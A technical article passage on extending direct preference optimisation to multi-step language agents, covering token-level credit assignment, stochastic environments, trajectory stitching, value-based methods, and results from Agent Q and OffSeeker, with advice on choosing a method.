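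Let $V(s)$ be the best expected score from state $s$ onwards, including future penalties, and let $Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1})$. (The paper includes the reference policy's log probability in $Q$, but keeping it separate gives the same result.) Choosing the next token is then the problem from DPO's original derivation, with $Q$ in place of the reward. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

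Taking logs and substituting for $Q$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

When we add this up over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the final token is zero, so

$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V(s_0).$$

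The left side is the implicit reward of the whole response. $V(s_0)$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ and cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

The training procedure is therefore unchanged, but each token's implicit reward now represents the token's advantage, with future KL penalties included in the values. For example, the prefix considered earlier, with two equally likely completions worth 0 and 2, has a value of 1.43 at $\beta = 1$. If each completion is a single token, the implicit rewards are −1.43 for the worse one and 0.57 for the better one.

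The paper proves that DPO can represent any token-level reward up to changes that don't affect the optimal policy. One such change adds 1 to the reward for reaching a prefix and subtracts 1 from the reward for every token that can follow it, which leaves every response's total reward the same. But training won't necessarily assign credit correctly, because with limited comparisons the credit each token gets depends on the data and on how the network generalises.

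The paper's evidence for credit assignment consists of a few examples. In one, the researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. A Pythia 2.8B model trained with DPO gave the altered words low implicit rewards and the other words about the same rewards as before. Searching over five candidate continuations at a time also raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15%, but a wider search made its summaries very long and lowered the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies.

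### When the environment is unpredictable

The derivation assumes that each action leads to only one possible next state. This is true of plain text, where choosing a token adds it to the prefix, and often nearly true of a code interpreter. It can fail when the model uses a website, which may change between visits, or asks a question, which two users may answer differently.

With random observations, $Q$ contains the average value of the next state instead of its actual value. The sum then becomes

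$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V(s_0) - \underbrace{\sum_t \big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]\big)}_{\text{luck}}.$$

The luck term generally differs between two trajectories, so it doesn't cancel. The DPO loss leaves it out, so training attributes the effects of good or bad luck to the agent's actions.

For example, suppose an agent can search a website or answer from memory. Searching earns 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2, while answering from memory always earns 1. If judges compare the results under Bradley-Terry, searching wins

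$$0.2\,\sigma(9) + 0.8\,\sigma(-1) \approx 41.5\%$$

of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and an even reference, DPO gives searching a probability of 41.5%, when the optimum is 73.1%. Luck has the same effect here as the hidden context in pooled labels. RLHF could avoid this error if its reward model scored finished trajectories correctly, because sampling from the environment would average over good and bad luck.

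*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) also relies on deterministic transitions when it extends DPO to many steps. It writes the loss in terms of how often a policy visits each state and action, and warns that the minimiser may violate the constraints that any real policy's visit frequencies must satisfy.

Developers also need to exclude the environment's text from the loss, because the policy doesn't choose it. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) do this in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* for models that solve maths problems with a code interpreter. They ran several rounds of sampling and training, checking only the final answers. Accuracy on MATH, the harder of their two tests, rose from 46.1% with supervised fine-tuning to 51.2% for Gemma 1.1 7B, and from 51.0% to 54.5% for Gemma 2 9B. Because each round used new samples, these gains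 don't show what a fixed dataset could achieve.

### Combining parts of different trajectories

Suppose an agent chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, reaches the same middle state either way, and then chooses between $c$ and $d$. The data contain two trajectories.

| Trajectory | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $c$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $b$, then $d$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are equal. If the reference gives all actions equal probability, DPO on evenly split labels has zero gradient and leaves the policy unchanged, with an average reward of 1. The optimal policy for $\beta = 1$, which chooses $a$ and $d$ 73% of the time each, has the same loss, as does a policy that chooses each only 27% of the time.

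Value backups, as in Q-learning, find the best combination of actions. In the middle state, $d$ is worth 1 and $c$ is worth 0, so the state is worth 1. Action $a$ is then worth $1 + 1 = 2$ and $b$ is worth $0 + 1 = 1$. The best plan is $a$ followed by $d$, which earns 2 even though no trajectory in the data contains it. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call combining parts of different trajectories in this way "stitching".

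Stitching here depends on knowing the reward for each step. With only the totals, value learning could not do it either. But DPO can also combine trajectories if the comparisons are informative enough. Suppose the data compare $a$–$c$ with $b$–$c$, and $b$–$d$ with $b$–$c$. The first comparison shows that $a$ is better than $b$ by 1, and the second that $d$ is better than $c$ by 1. If the policy's second choice depends only on the middle state, DPO learns the optimal policy, which favours $a$ followed by $d$.

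The shared middle state rarely exists in plain text. Prefixes that start with different tokens stay different, so $d$ never follows $a$ in the data. A network may still generalise from one prefix to the other, but the backup doesn't connect them. Value methods also lose a statistical advantage here. They need the data to cover individual states and actions, which is usually easier than covering whole trajectories. But in text the final state contains the whole response, so the two requirements are equivalent.

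Agents can reach the same state by different routes if their state leaves out irrelevant history. A shopping basket might contain the same items whatever order the agent added them in, and a code repository might be identical after two different sequences of edits. Most language agents, however, keep a history as part of their state. *SDPO* (2025), which applies DPO to segments of dialogues, notes that every pair of history and reply is unique. *Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) shortens a web agent's history by dropping earlier pages but keeps its earlier actions, so different routes to the same page still lead to different states.

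Removing more history makes stitching easier but can also make it wrong. If $a$ uses up a budget that $d$ needs, the two middle states are not equivalent, and the plan worth 2 is impossible.

### Value learning for language models

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell and colleagues introduced in 2022, adapts IQL to language models. As *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it, ILQL learns $Q$ and $V$ as IQL does, then chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage. In the two-trajectory example, the middle state has a value of 0.7 when the expectile is 0.7. Action $a$ is then worth 1.7 and $b$ 0.7, so ILQL favors the right combination.

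The same paper uses a simpler method, Monte Carlo regression, which trains $Q$ to predict the rewards that actually followed each action. In the example, it learns to choose $d$ over $c$, but it values $a$ and $b$ equally because each trajectory earned 1 in total. Choosing the higher-valued action at each step would earn 1.5 on average. Monte Carlo regression avoids errors that spread through backups, but it can't fully combine the trajectories.

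ILQL treats every token as an action, so a task with 14 utterances of 200 tokens each has a horizon of 2,800 steps. In 2024, Putta and colleagues judged that ILQL and similar methods had not scaled to modern language models. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) shortens the horizon by treating each utterance as one action. It adds two small networks to the language model, one for $Q$ and one for $V$, and trains them on single transitions with IQL's expectile loss. It then trains the policy to favour utterances with higher estimated values.

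Other methods assign credit to steps without passing value estimates back from later steps to earlier ones. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes SWiRL, which generates multi-step trajectories, has a model judge each step, and applies reinforcement learning to the parts that pass. BCPG-NSA looks for correct steps inside failed chains of reasoning, so that training doesn't penalise them along with the mistake.

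*AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains tool-using agents on one batch of exploratory trajectories, without a quality filter or a program to check success. It gives each action a credit and uses it as a weight in the training objective, strengthening informative actions and suppressing ineffective ones. This method resembles advantage-weighted regression, but its success depends heavily on how accurate the credits are.

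*COBALT* (2026) combines offline and online training for multi-turn code generation. It cuts recorded trajectories into partial ones, has the current model write only the next turn, and trains on that turn's immediate reward. The model gets feedback on its own output without repeating whole tasks. But training only on the immediate reward would undervalue an action that helps later, such as reading documentation before writing code.

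### Agent Q and step-level comparisons

Agent Q (2024) is an early test of DPO on long web tasks. Its trajectory-level loss adds up the log ratios of the agent's actions in each complete attempt. According to *SDPO*, an earlier method, ETO, used this kind of loss without a rigorous proof. The token-level derivation provides that proof if the environment is deterministic and both attempts start from the same state and run to the end. If a token limit cuts an attempt short, the value of its last state remains in the sum.

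Putta and colleagues first trained a model on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 11,000 tasks for training and 1,087 for testing. The starting model completed 28.6% of the test tasks. Fine-tuning on successful attempts raised this to 31.3%, and DPO on successful and failed attempts raised it to 40.6%, though a chart in the paper gives 37.5%. The DPO agent rarely looked past the first page of search results, so comparing outcomes had not taught it to explore well.

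The full method builds comparisons between single actions. On each page, the model proposes several actions and ranks them. A tree search tries promising ones, follows them to the end of the task, and records how often each succeeds. The value of an action is a weighted average of its success rate and its rank, and two actions whose values differ enough form a DPO pair.

Putta and colleagues state that DPO on such pairs gives the optimal policy if preferences follow $\sigma(Q(s,a_w) - Q(s,a_l))$. Averaging over repeated attempts also removes the problem with luck. In the website example, $Q$ is 2 for searching and 1 for memory, so step-level comparisons would favour searching 73.1% of the time. The actual method does not meet this condition because it always labels the higher-valued action as the winner, and it estimates values using a limited search with an imperfect policy.

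The next experiments used Llama 3 70B Instruct on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site. Bookings took an average of 13.9 steps, compared with 6.8 for WebShop tasks. GPT-4V evaluated whether each booking succeeded.

| Method | Success without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% | 84.3% |
| Then trajectory-level DPO | 71.8% | – |
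| Then step-level DPO, success rates only | 75.2% | – |
| Then step-level DPO, success rates and rankings | 81.7% | 95.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating 600 successful attempts. Step-level comparisons beat trajectory-level ones by 3.4 points, and the model's rankings added another 6.5. On WebShop, the full method beat trajectory-level DPO by only 0.9 points, which fits the idea that credit assignment matters more in longer tasks. But the tree search also collected different data, so finer credit assignment may not explain the whole gain. The search also used a live website, and Putta and colleagues warn that its mistakes with payments or emails could be hard to reverse.

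### OffSeeker and the cost of staying offline

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, argue that research agents can do well without online reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 33,000 filtered trajectories, then had the model attempt each task several times. A language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. They paired the two best attempts with the two worst and kept only pairs with a clear winner, which left about 21,000 comparisons for trajectory-level DPO. The compared attempts therefore came from the reference policy, as DPO's original pipeline assumes.

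The table compares OffSeeker with agents trained online. GAIA tests general assistant tasks, the BrowseComp tests require finding obscure facts on the web, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of difficult academic questions. Arrows show scores before and after preference or reinforcement learning.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B, DPO | 47.6 → 51.5 | 24.2 → 26.6 | 10.6 → 12.8 | 11.7 → 13.8 |
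| WebExplorer 8B, online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| DeepDive 9B, online | – | 15.7 → 15.1 | 5.6 → 6.3 | – |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, online | 66.0 → 74.1 | 28.3 → 44.1 | 24.4 → 35.3 | 23.9 → 30.6 |

On two more tests, DPO added 1.0 and 1.7 points. OffSeeker beat WebExplorer on three of the six tests and lost on the other three, including both versions of BrowseComp. The two were trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of online training.

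The gains within each system are more informative. Online training improved WebSailor-v2 by 6.7 to 15.8 points, far more than DPO improved OffSeeker, although WebSailor-v2 is a larger model. Online training barely helped DeepDive. *OffSeeker* shows that a small agent can become competitive without online training, but it doesn't show that DPO provides most of the improvement that online training could.

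DPO's gains are also small compared with other differences among the paper's results. In a separate test of context length, OffSeeker scored 56.3% on GAIA and 30.0% on BrowseComp-ZH at the longest setting, 4.8 and 3.4 points above the main results. However, Zhou and colleagues report that the improvements over the baselines are statistically significant.

The OffSeeker paper makes a stronger case on cost. In its trial, 50 steps of online training with GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. It estimates search fees of over $2,918 for WebExplorer and $4,300 for DeepDive. Its figure of zero for OffSeeker leaves out the searches needed to collect the training data. At the paper's price of $1 per 1,000 calls and an average of 11.2 tool calls per task, the 33,000 fine-tuning trajectories alone would cost up to about $370. But developers pay this only once and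 can reuse the trajectories in later experiments.

### Choosing a method

| Method | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level DPO | Short tasks, repeatable environments, several complete attempts per task | Good actions take the blame for failures, and luck counts as skill |
| Step-level comparisons | Long tasks that the developer can restart midway, or a reliable judge of single steps | The judge prefers steps that look good but don't help |
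| Value-based offline learning | Large logs with step rewards and states that recur | Value errors spread backwards |
| Online training | A safe, cheap environment and a reliable check of success | High cost, instability and harmful actions during training |

Supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts should usually come first. It accounted for most of Agent Q's gain on OpenTable, and it produces a policy that succeeds often enough to supply both winning and losing attempts for preference pairs. Trajectory-level DPO is then the next step that needs the fewest resources.

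A developer can check how predictable the environment is by replaying the same recorded actions several times. If the outcome often changes, a single comparison between two attempts is weak evidence about which actions were better. In that case, the developer should average several attempts from the same state or use a method that estimates expected values.

Restarting failed attempts from intermediate states shows whether credit assignment is the problem. If the current policy succeeds in 60% of restarts from just before an action but 10% from just after it, that action was probably the mistake, and the state before it is a good place to collect step-level comparisons. With ten restarts, a 60% success rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so detecting small differences takes many more. When restarting is impossible, the developer can check a judge's step labels against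 the outcomes of some finished tasks, then use the judge to label individual steps.

Value backups are worth the added complexity mainly when different trajectories pass through the same states. The developer can count how often this happens after removing state details that don't affect later steps. If states almost never recur, Monte Carlo regression or weighted imitation is simpler and works nearly as well. If states do recur but the logs contain only final outcomes, the developer should first try to obtain step rewards, because backups alone can't recover them.

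Online training becomes more attractive when the agent keeps reaching states that the logs don't cover, such as those that follow its own mistakes. It is much safer in a simulator or with a test account than on a live website. If neither is available, the developer can collect a new batch of supervised attempts, label the steps where the agent went wrong, and train offline again.
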